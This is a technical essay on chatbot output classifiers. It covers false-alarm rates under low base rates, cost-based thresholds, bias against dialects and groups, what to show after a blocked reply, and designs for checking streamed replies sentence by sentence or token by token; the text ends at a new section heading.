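Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies and 1% of them are offensive. Its output classifier catches 90% of the offensive replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The table shows the results for this case and for the same case with only 0.1% of replies offensive.

| | 1% offensive | 0.1% offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies caught | 900 | 90 |
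| Offensive replies missed | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies blocked | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 31% | 4% |
| Acceptable replies blocked for each offensive one caught | 2.2 | 22 |

The better-behaved chatbot writes a tenth as many offensive replies, but the guard raises about as many false alarms, because almost all replies from both chatbots are acceptable. Nearly all of the guard's blocks for this chatbot are therefore mistakes. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about nine in 10,000 acceptable replies.

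The same classifier would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the replies are offensive, so precision measured on such a set doesn't apply to real conversations. A threshold can also go out of date. If the developer trains the next version of the chatbot to behave better, the old threshold will produce about as many false alarms while preventing less harm.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

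A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of moderation models, combines them in one formula:

cost = (1 − π) × *F* + π × λ × *M*

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, *F* is the share of harmless content that the guard flags, and *M* is the share of harmful content that it misses. λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

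With no guard, *F* is 0 and *M* is 1, so the cost is π × λ. Setting the two costs equal gives the value of λ above which the guard is worth having:

λ = (1 − π) × *F* / (π × (1 − *M*))

This is the same as the last row of the table. When 1% of replies are offensive, the guard is worth having if a miss is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and this threshold rises to 22 times when only 0.1% are offensive.

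Hu tested models on about 200 examples from each of seven public datasets, and half of the examples were harmful. The last column below applies the break-even formula to some of the results, assuming 1% of real content is harmful.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 20 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 21 |
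| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 91 |

Hu finds that OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the six main models, a group that excludes GPT-4.1 mini, when 5% of content or less is harmful. But that comparison leaves out having no guard, and OLMo is never the best choice among OLMo, Qwen and no guard. Having no guard gives a lower expected loss than either model if a miss is less than 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and Qwen gives a lower expected loss than OLMo if a miss is more than 20 times as bad.

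The break-even values are probably too high for ordinary conversation, because the seven sets contain many deliberately difficult examples. Another limitation is that most of the examples are user messages or general statements rather than chatbot replies. Models built as guards had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful examples and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

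### Turning costs into thresholds

Suppose that a guard's score is the true probability *p* that a reply is offensive. Blocking the reply has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and showing it has an expected cost of *p* × λ. The guard should therefore block when *p* is above 1 / (1 + λ). The costs in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Kind of reply | How many false alarms one miss is worth | Block above |
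|---|---|---|
| Swearing, in a chatbot for adults | 1 | 50% |
| Swearing, in a chatbot for children | 9 | 10% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 99 | 1% |

A single threshold for every category and audience would be wrong for at least two of these rows. False alarms also do more harm in some settings than in others. A support service for survivors of domestic abuse needs to discuss violence, so it might set a higher threshold for violent content than a general chatbot would.

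Real scores are rarely true probabilities. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, and corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. The best constant ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. For example, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and a constant of 2.7 lowers them to about 3 to 1, or 75%.

That 75% is still correct only for a test set in which half the examples are harmful. If 1% of real replies are offensive, and replies of each kind resemble those in the test set, the odds have to be divided by another 99, which gives a probability of about 3%. A reply that scores 0.95 may therefore be almost certainly fine, although a 3% probability would still be enough to justify blocking a reply that might encourage self-harm.

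An operator can choose a threshold by testing several on labelled conversations. Xu and colleagues did this with a classifier that detected messages about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. They looked for a threshold at which the classifier found enough of the conversations about these topics without flagging too much ordinary small talk. They chose 0.7 for sex and relationships and 0.55 for everything else. The classifier found only 32% of the relevant messages about sex and relationships, compared with 71–89% for the other topics.

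A threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services, including Google Jigsaw's Perspective. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements with few slurs, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, a set of short, more explicit posts, it flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones.

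The ToxiGen result seems to be due mainly to a threshold that was set too high. Given one hateful and one harmless statement, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements. Hartmann and colleagues ask the services to give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

Viola used the same threshold for user messages and candidate replies. A false alarm on a message made the bot express discomfort, but one on a candidate usually went unnoticed, so a lower threshold for candidates would have made more sense.

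### Who gets the false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 2% is an average, and the rate for some users can be much higher. If false alarms are independent, someone who receives 20 replies has about a 33% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked at a 2% rate, and about a 56% chance at 4%.

Concern about dialect goes back to two studies from 2019, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the labels contributed to the bias. Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five.

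These studies tested what people wrote, but the problem can also affect an output guard if the chatbot adopts the user's style or if the guard reads the user's messages for context.

Recent guards are built on language models trained on very little text in some dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up as little as 0.007–0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts in five varieties of English (African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican). One filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service caught too few harmful ones. But image prompts differ from chatbot replies, and Hu doesn't break down results by dialect, so the size of the dialect gap in current output guards is unclear.

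Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services also flagged too much counter-speech, which challenges hateful remarks, and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The team ran these tests in 2024, and the services may have changed since.

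In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three newer guards on sentences from the web. All three more often flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people than those that mentioned cisgender people.

| Guard | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
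| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high because an older filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison. The two groups of sentences may also differ in other ways. For instance, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a list of sexual words matched 99.3% of them, so many may have come from pornographic pages.

Many of the guards' flags still seem to have been wrong. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the flagged text. However, the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding what to remove from training data rather than what a chatbot should say.

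A fairer test changes only the name of the group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled in 421 sentence templates for each of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) and had four current language models classify the sentences. The differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. The differences in the full test set came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which the set includes for only some groups.

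This suggests that current models react less to the name of a group than older classifiers did, although only 96 of the templates were harmless. It doesn't contradict the web results, because real sentences about different groups contain different words. A guard that misreads reclaimed slurs will still block more replies to the people who use them.

Two of the four models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. For example, Hy4 Preview missed "Women are just so sickening". In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but described at least one other version as an attack on a group. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did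 not close the gap.

Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy for unequal false alarms because, while it would reduce them for everyone, it would also let through more hateful replies, perhaps especially about women. A better approach is to train the guard on harmless examples of the dialects, reclaimed words and counter-speech it misclassifies, and then test it on matched sentences.

### What to show instead of the blocked reply

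The harm from a false alarm depends on what the user sees instead. If the replacement is another good reply, the user loses almost nothing, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

| Replacement | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| The next candidate | Several replies are ready and at least one passes | The guard blocks them all, or the rest are poor |
| A new attempt by the same model | The model rarely writes bad replies | The conversation encourages bad replies, or the model has no randomness |
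| A fixed reply | Nothing else has passed | It comes up often, or the user needs a real answer |
| A change of subject | The conversation is casual | The user has a task to finish or is upset |
| A pointer to human help | The user may be in danger | The user is fine, or the service isn't available where they live |
| Another model | The first model is malfunctioning | The guard is reacting to the user's own words |

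A guard's decisions on seven candidate replies aren't independent, because the candidates all answer the same message. If a user asks what a particular slur means, every useful answer may contain the word, and the guard may block them all. If the decisions were independent and the guard blocked each candidate with a probability of 2%, it would block all seven about once in 800 billion turns.

The system then needs a reply that a person wrote in advance, and that reply should skip the guards. Otherwise, a repetition check like Viola's could reject it the second time the bot tried to use it.

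A fixed reply can also be a poor experience for the user. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Stanford's Alexa Prize bot, whose last resort was a sentence such as "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that." The team thought this made users feel ignored, so they added a language model to write a more understanding response when almost nothing else was available. They discarded any responses that asked questions or gave advice, and another part of the bot then suggested a new topic. Generating this response was usually the slowest step in the turn.

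### Trying again

Generating another reply works well after a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer. It is riskier when the model is likely to write something offensive, because each attempt may produce an offensive reply that the guard misses.

Suppose a hostile conversation makes half of the model's replies offensive, and the guard again catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. With a fixed reply after every block, the user sees an offensive reply 5% of the time. If the system instead keeps trying until a reply passes, the proportion is:

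0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 9.3%

In a friendly conversation where only 1% of replies are offensive, the difference is negligible, since the figure is 0.10% in both cases. A reasonable rule is to allow one or two new attempts and then use a fixed reply. Trying again doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, as it does under greedy decoding or the beam search that Xu and colleagues used.

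A reply blocked for looping needs different treatment from one blocked as offensive. The user has done nothing wrong, so changing the subject or expressing discomfort would be baffling. Unless the reply contains a complete answer before the loop, the system should try again with different settings, such as a higher temperature or a penalty on repeated sequences, because the same settings may well produce another loop.

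Handing the conversation to another model can also help, as it did when QwQ-32B took over the letter-pairing problem. The second model's reply needs the same checks. For offensive content, switching models helps only if the first model caused the problem. If the guard is reacting to something the user wrote, it may block the second model's answer too.

### How people react to the replacement

Xu and colleagues tested two replacement replies on friendly conversations. They trained one version of BlenderBot to reply "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" when something looked unsafe, and to thank the user for talking. Another version asked, "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested one of 1,087 topics at random. Neither version used a separate classifier during the conversation.

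Crowdworkers then read a conversation with one of these bots and one with the ordinary BlenderBot, and chose which bot they would prefer to talk to for a long time. They preferred the ordinary BlenderBot to the version with the fixed reply by 60% to 40%, a statistically significant difference. They preferred it to the version that changed the subject by 54% to 46%, which was not significant.

The comparison gives little support for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that changing the subject is more engaging. The second bot changed the subject in 0.0% of its replies in those conversations, so the raters were judging a bot that rarely, if ever, used its replacement reply.

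The bots with separate classifiers, which all changed the subject after a flag, provide better evidence.

| Classifier | Replies that changed the subject | Raters who preferred the guarded bot |
|---|---|---|
| Older safety classifier | 4.9% | 55% |
| New safety classifier | 2.6% | 45% |
| New safety classifier, with automatically labelled data | 0.3% | 51% |
| Trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 0.3% | 47% |
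| Sensitive topics only | 8.0% | 37% |
| New safety classifier and sensitive topics | 8.0% | 50% |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and sensitive topics | 4.8% | 51% |

Only the 37% is significantly different from an even split, and Xu and colleagues say they don't know why. Another bot changed the subject just as often, about once every dozen replies, and tied, so a dislike of subject changes doesn't easily explain the result. With seven comparisons, one significant result could also be due to chance.

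These results suggest that people don't much mind a change of subject in up to about 5% of replies, but the effect at 8% is unclear. However, the raters only read the conversations, and users might mind more when the bot interrupts their own story. The bot trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue changed the subject in 0.3% of replies, or about one in 330, so most users would rarely notice.

There is also some evidence from real users. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, assigned new users of Chai, a chatbot app, to different models and counted how many came back after 30 days. Compared with the baseline, one model had 27.6% more returning users without moderation and 34.5% more with a layer that rejected unsafe text. The moderated version therefore had about 5% more returning users than the unmoderated one.

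Chai's own researchers ran this study, and they don't report how many users were in each group, whether the difference was statistically significant, or what users saw after a rejection. Still, the result suggests that a guard doesn't necessarily drive users away, even from an entertainment app.

### Answering repeated abuse

Many blocked replies follow abuse from the user. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive. How the chatbot replies to one insult can influence whether the user sends another.

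Paranjape and colleagues tested several replies to offensive messages from real users. When a message matched a list of offensive phrases, the bot gave one of these replies, and the team measured how often the user was offensive again in the same conversation.

| Reply | Users who were offensive again |
|---|---|
| Politely avoid the subject, use the user's name, suggest a new topic | 34.6% |
| Politely avoid the subject, use the user's name | 39.1% |
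| Show empathy, suggest a new topic | 46.1% |
| Ask why the user said it | 52.0% |
| Politely avoid the subject | 55.4% |
| Confront the user, suggest a new topic | 56.7% |
| Politely avoid the subject, suggest a new topic | 58.3% |
| Ask why the user said it, use the user's name | 63.8% |

The margins of error are 4 to 7 percentage points. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that avoidance with a name and a new topic works better than empathy, but the empathetic reply didn't use a name. Among the three replies that suggested a new topic without using a name, empathy did best, by more than 10 points. The table doesn't include an empathetic reply with a name, which might have done better still.

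Users who give a bot their name may be more cooperative to begin with, which could explain part of the effect of using names. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021), by three members of the same team, describes the name as one that the user had volunteered. But this can't be the whole explanation, because using the name made matters worse when the bot asked why. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the question and the name together prompted users to defend themselves.

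People who only read the exchanges have somewhat different preferences. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate replies from existing systems. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while ratings of other replies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. A designer might therefore choose a polite refusal for severe abuse even if avoidance leads to fewer repeats. Dinan and colleagues also warn that a reply can reduce repeat offences without being safe in the wider conversation. For example, a bot that responds to a racist remark by cheerfully suggesting a chat about films leaves the remark unchallenged.

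Current assistants vary widely in how they handle abuse. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants harmless tasks and followed a script that moved from frustration to sustained insults over five turns. The table shows the final reply in 48 conversations for five of the assistants.

| Assistant | Ended the conversation with no way back | Still did some work on the task |
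|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 44 |

Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 conversations but usually paused the task. The models wrote these replies themselves and the script didn't change with their answers, so the experiment can't show which approach calms people down. It does show that "refusal" covers several choices, so a designer writing a replacement reply to abusive users has to decide separately whether to object to the insult, whether to continue the task and whether to leave the conversation open.

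### When the user is upset

None of these experiments measured how a blocked reply or a refusal affects someone in distress, so that effect is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues explicitly excluded replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves.

Changing the subject could go wrong. One training example pairs the message "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" with a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. This might be fine for someone who is joking, but a lonely user could think the bot didn't want to listen.

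False alarms can cause the same problem. In one of the harmless texts in Hu's test, the writer describes coming out to their parents as the hardest thing they ever had to do, but also the most freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged it. A chatbot that used either model to check messages could respond to a personal disclosure with an apology or a random new topic.

Viola handled signs of distress separately from offensive language, using standard replies that the Alexa Prize organisers supplied. This separation seems right, because a system can check for distress first so that the offensiveness guard doesn't determine the reply. A fixed reply is also safer here than another reply from a model that has just produced something harmful.

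A chatbot can also suggest human help by mistake. Someone who writes "this homework is killing me" doesn't need a crisis line, and might stop confiding in a chatbot that kept suggesting one. If the signs are ambiguous, the bot can acknowledge what the user said and ask a simple question before it gives a crisis line's number. If the danger seems immediate, it should give the number at once. In either case, the number has to work in the user's country, and the reply should make clear that the user can keep talking.

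## Checking a reply while it is being written

A guard can't check a whole reply until the model has finished writing it. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes six seconds, and the user sees nothing during that time if the chatbot waits for the check. Many chatbots therefore stream their replies, showing the text as the model writes it. The guard then has to check an unfinished reply, and the user may read the offensive part before the guard acts.

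Suppose a guard checks the text every 20 tokens and each check takes 0.1 seconds. If an insult starts just after one check, the model writes 20 tokens before the next check begins and 5 more while it runs, so up to about 25 tokens, or some 19 words, can appear before the guard can stop the reply. "People that age should stay indoors, where they can't hurt anyone" has only 11 words, so the user could read all of it and part of the next sentence. Checking every 5 tokens would reduce the maximum to about 10 tokens but take four times as many checks. Both figures assume that the guard recognises the insult at the first check after it starts.

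The main designs differ in how much text they hold back and which model does the checking.

| Design | Delay for the user | Computing cost | Text already shown when the guard acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole reply | Writing time plus one check | One check | None |
| Release checked sentences | First sentence plus one check | One check per sentence | Earlier sentences, which passed |
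| Score every token with a separate guard | None, or a few milliseconds per token if the software waits for each score | A second model running alongside the first | Everything up to the flag |
| Read the generating model's internal activity | Roughly 1–2% more time | A small addition to the first model's work | Everything up to the flag |

### Holding back the whole reply

Viola finished generating each reply before speaking it, because its ranker compared complete candidates. This also suited a voice device, which can't take back a sentence it has spoken.

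The delay became a problem during the competition. In the third week of March 2021, Viola received many low ratings, which Cho and colleagues attribute mainly to slow turns. Some turns reached the software's 20-second timeout. By the end of the month, the team had brought all response times below 10 seconds.

One improvement was to make twice as many parallel calls to the less predictable components and continue once half the calls had finished, so a few slow calls no longer delayed the reply. This cut the average response time of Amazon's two conversational models by almost half a second.

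Cho and colleagues then found no relationship between delay and ratings. They conclude that delay doesn't significantly affect ratings if a conversation's average delay stays below 3.5 seconds and no turn's delay reaches 10 seconds. But they didn't vary the delay deliberately, and a single rating for a whole conversation could hide annoyance at one slow turn. People speaking to a voice device in 2021 may also have been more patient than people who use text chatbots now.

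It seems reasonable for a chatbot that says a sentence or two at a time to hold back each reply until the guard has checked all of it. A 40-token reply takes 0.8 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second, and a fast guard adds only a few hundredths of a second. The same approach would frustrate users if a reply took half a minute to write.

### Releasing one sentence at a time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a guard that works one sentence behind the model:

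1. The model writes the first sentence into a buffer that the user can't see.
2. The guard checks this sentence, together with the user's message, while the model writes the second.
3. If the first sentence passes, the software shows it. The guard then checks the first two sentences together while the model writes the third.
4. If a check fails, the software stops the model and withholds the unchecked text.

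The checks add little delay because they overlap with the writing. Yu and colleagues simulated this with replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, where each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. With overlapping checks, only the last one adds time, so the delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk slightly faster than the guard checks one, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures measure the extra time to finish the reply. The user also waits for the first sentence, which takes about 0.2 seconds for 10 tokens at 50 tokens a second.

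SentGuard has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples cut off near the sentence where harm first appears. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones at some point.

Training on partial replies helped the guard catch harmful replies early. On WildGuardTest, the final version caught 89% of them within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the same weakness in ordinary guards, which judge complete replies better than partial ones and so tend to stop a harmful reply late.

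### Scoring every token

An ordinary guard also needs a lot of computation to check a growing reply, because it may read the same text many times. If it rereads a 320-token reply from the start after every 32 tokens, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the reply. Some guards also write out a verdict, and Lenin and colleagues point out that doing this after every token would multiply the computation by the length of the verdict.

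Streaming guards avoid both problems. They store their calculations for the earlier text, process only the new token, and compute a score directly from the model's final internal state. HaloGuard 2.0 and the streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both work this way. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version scores about two points lower than the version that reads complete replies.

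Scoring every token gives the guard many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, independently each time, it would stop about 4.9% of harmless 500-token replies. Qwen3Guard therefore acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. This delays it by one token and would almost eliminate false alarms if mistakes were independent. Real mistakes are less independent, because neighbouring scores are based on nearly the same text.

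The guard also can't use words that the model hasn't written yet. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming guards therefore block too much sensitive but harmless text and miss some attempts to trick the model. For instance, a reply might begin, "Some people will tell you that immigrants are criminals," and then explain why that is false. A guard that judges only the opening could stop the reply before the correction.

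#### Finding where the harm starts

Most training data labels a whole reply as safe or harmful, but a streaming guard needs to learn to judge an unfinished one. Qwen3Guard's developers labeled individual tokens automatically. They cut each harmful reply off at successive tokens and had several models continue it from each point. A cut-off point counted as harmful if at least 85% of the completed replies were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point unsafe. They labeled every token after the first such point as harmful.

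StreamGuard, from Kavumba and colleagues, instead forecasts how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be. For each partial reply in the training data, four models wrote four continuations each. Qwen3Guard scored all 16 completed replies for harm, and the average became StreamGuard's training target. If 12 replies scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. A reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but StreamGuard should give it a high score because most continuations would contain them.

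Kavumba and colleagues tested both guards on 813 harmful replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. "On time" means the guard acted before that sentence ended.

| Guard, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless replies to dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 4.6%. A more aggressive version of StreamGuard, trained using the worst continuation rather than the average, missed only 3.8% of the harmful replies but wrongly flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones.

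#### Keeping up with the model

A token guard can run alongside the model without holding anything back. If the guard takes *r* milliseconds for each decision and the model takes *g* milliseconds for each token, the number of extra tokens shown while the guard is deciding is approximately:

extra tokens = *r* / *g*, rounded up, minus 1

For a guard that takes 25 milliseconds and a model that takes 10, the formula gives two extra tokens. If the guard is faster than the model, it gives none. The StreamGuard versions took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, compared with 9.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 99.2 for a 70-billion-parameter one, so all of them could keep up with both. The formula doesn't count harmful text that appears before the guard recognises it.

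The largest StreamGuard takes almost as long per token as the smaller Llama model, so running both could nearly double the computation. A smaller guard may be enough. A version with 1 billion parameters took 3.7 milliseconds and missed only 3.5% of the harmful replies, although it acted late on 4.2%.

An operator can also hold each token until the guard has scored it, as in *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026). This guard learns from labels for whole replies, which training gradually refines into targets for individual tokens.

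### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A guard can use these numbers instead of processing the text again with a second model.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard of this kind from Alibaba. The guard leaves the generating model unchanged and combines the numbers the model computes at selected layers to calculate a risk score. Two versions also keep a running summary of the reply, which usually made them more accurate on replies than a version that judged each position separately. To save time, PGuard can update the summary at every token but calculate the score only once every few tokens.

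PGuard added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time on a model with 122 billion parameters. It flagged 2.3–2.8% of replies in ordinary harmless conversations. But it needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company using someone else's model over the internet usually doesn't have. The developer also has to train a new guard for each model.

Of the harmful replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. These early flags may have depended partly on the user's message, which PGuard also takes as input, so the figure doesn't show that it can detect harmful content in the reply itself that early. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 also flagged replies partly because of the user's message. The figure excludes harmful replies that PGuard missed.

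NExT-Guard reads the internal activity of a guard rather than of the chatbot. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that a guard trained on complete replies already contains signals about individual tokens, so there is no need for token-level labels. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method has four steps:

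1. Run the guard on complete replies labelled safe or harmful, and record the strongest activation of each feature in each reply.
2. Score each feature by the difference between its average in harmful and safe replies, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. A high score means that the feature distinguishes the two groups reliably.
3. Keep the best features, typically 32.
4. At each new token, multiply each feature's activation by its score and add up the results. Stop the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

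Fang and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.3 for NExT-Guard on three sets of replies, compared with 77.0 for the best earlier streaming guard they tested. The *PGuard* team ran the method on eight sets, with their own calibration and an ordinary language model instead of a guard, and got an average of 63.4. On the three sets used in both studies, their average was 78.2. The worst results came from sets that Fang and colleagues hadn't used, including XSTest, where NExT-Guard scored 17.9. The method may therefore need careful adjustment before it works on new kinds of reply.

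### The dispute over token-level checks

Researchers publishing in 2026 disagree about whether a guard should judge individual tokens. Yu and colleagues say that tokens carry too little meaning, which makes decisions unstable and false alarms frequent. Fang and colleagues accept token-by-token decisions but say that training on token labels makes guards react to keywords before any harm appears. Kavumba and colleagues also score every token and report good results.

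All three compared their own guard with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, using the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Measure | Qwen3Guard, streaming | The study's own guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Harmful replies caught within two sentences | 77.8% | 90.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Harmless replies flagged | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Kavumba and colleagues | Harmful replies stopped on time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
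| Fang and colleagues | Timing of the first flag | Often before the first harmful token | Close to the first harmful token |

The first two rows are averages over the four test sets that Yu and colleagues didn't create. These averages give little support to the claim about false alarms, since the two guards are nearly equal and Qwen3Guard did slightly better on two of the four sets. SentGuard's advantage is that it catches harmful replies sooner.

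That seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that Qwen3Guard acts too early, but the two studies measured timing differently. Fang and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard's flags with the first explicitly harmful token in 300 replies chosen because the harm was easy to locate, while Yu and colleagues counted sentences from the start of the reply. A guard could react too soon to obvious keywords and still be slow to recognise harm that builds up gradually.

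The "on time" measure can't answer the question, because it also counts flags raised before the harm begins. In 91% of the 813 replies, the first sentence was harmful, so a guard that stopped every reply immediately would get a perfect score. The same problem affects the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, which found that the first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86% of cases.

The training data probably matters more than whether the guard checks tokens or sentences. StreamGuard and SentGuard raised false alarms on similar shares of the harmless XSTest replies, 4.5% and 4.6%, and SentGuard improved greatly after training on partial replies. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same model on the same examples and changing only how often it checks. Until one does, releasing each sentence after it has been checked looks safer for a text chatbot, mainly because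 users don't see unchecked text.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Running fast rules before a classifier makes sense because the classifier can then skip any reply the rules have rejected. Viola's guards reduced its ranker's work in the same way.

Running the faster check first saves little time if few replies fail it. Suppose a repetition rule takes 0.1 milliseconds, a classifier takes 36, and the rule rejects 1% of replies. Running the rule first takes 0.1 + 0.99 × 36 = 35.7 milliseconds on average, about 1% less than running both every time. If a reply needs two slow checks, running them at the same time reduces the delay more than changing their order.

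Skipping the second check for replies that pass the first saves much more compute. PGuard can score all the text and send only flagged content to a slower guard that uses reasoning. If the first check takes 1 unit of compute per reply, the second takes 50, and the first flags 5% of replies, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units, compared with 50 for running the second guard on every reply. The software can pause the display of the flagged 5% until the second check finishes.

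This arrangement misses every harmful reply that the first guard misses. If the first guard catches 95% of harmful replies and the second confirms 90% of those, the system stops only 85.5%. The first guard should therefore have a low threshold, since the second can correct its false alarms. A repetition rule can't replace the first guard, because it doesn't check whether a reply is offensive.

### Stopping a runaway reply

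A loop detector saves computation only if it runs while the model is writing. Suppose a reasoning model with a limit of 30,000 tokens starts repeating a 15-token sentence after 2,000 tokens. The 30-token rule from Pipis and colleagues would detect the loop 315 tokens later. Stopping there would save 27,685 tokens, or about nine minutes at 50 tokens a second.

The check takes little computation because the software can keep a running count of token sequences and update it with each new token, without searching the whole answer again. The software should also check hidden reasoning, because a loop there uses just as much computation even though the user sees only a long wait.

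Stopping harmful replies early saves far fewer tokens than stopping loops. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful reply, depending on the test set. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, that is less than half a token per reply overall. Stopping loops like the one above would save about 28 tokens per reply if they were equally common.

### Text the user has already seen

If the guard acts before any text has appeared, the software can replace the reply without the user noticing. Once part of the reply is on the screen, the software has to either leave it unfinished or visibly remove it.

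Removing harmful text after it appears is usually better than leaving it, but removal can't undo the harm if the user has already read or copied the text. At 50 tokens a second, text appears faster than most people read, so a quick removal may still come before the user reaches the worst part. Speech can't be removed once it is heard, so a voice system should check at least a full sentence before saying it.

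Releasing a reply one sentence at a time reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the fourth sentence fails the check, the user can already see the three that passed. Those three may be a harmless introduction, or they may be the first steps of instructions that weren't recognisably dangerous until the fourth. The software should therefore be able to remove sentences it has already shown. If the reply fails because it is stuck in a loop, the software only has to remove the repetition.

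A false alarm is also more annoying when text disappears while someone is reading it. One solution is to use two thresholds. At the lower one, the software pauses the display and runs a more careful check. It removes text immediately only at the higher one. If it removes something, it should show a short explanation and, as with any blocked reply, delete the text from the conversation history.

Checking the complete reply at the end is also worthwhile, because the guard then has all the context. However, a false alarm at that point would remove an answer the user may have finished reading, so for mild offences it may be better to record the problem than to withdraw the text.

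## Filtering replies compared with training the model to avoid them

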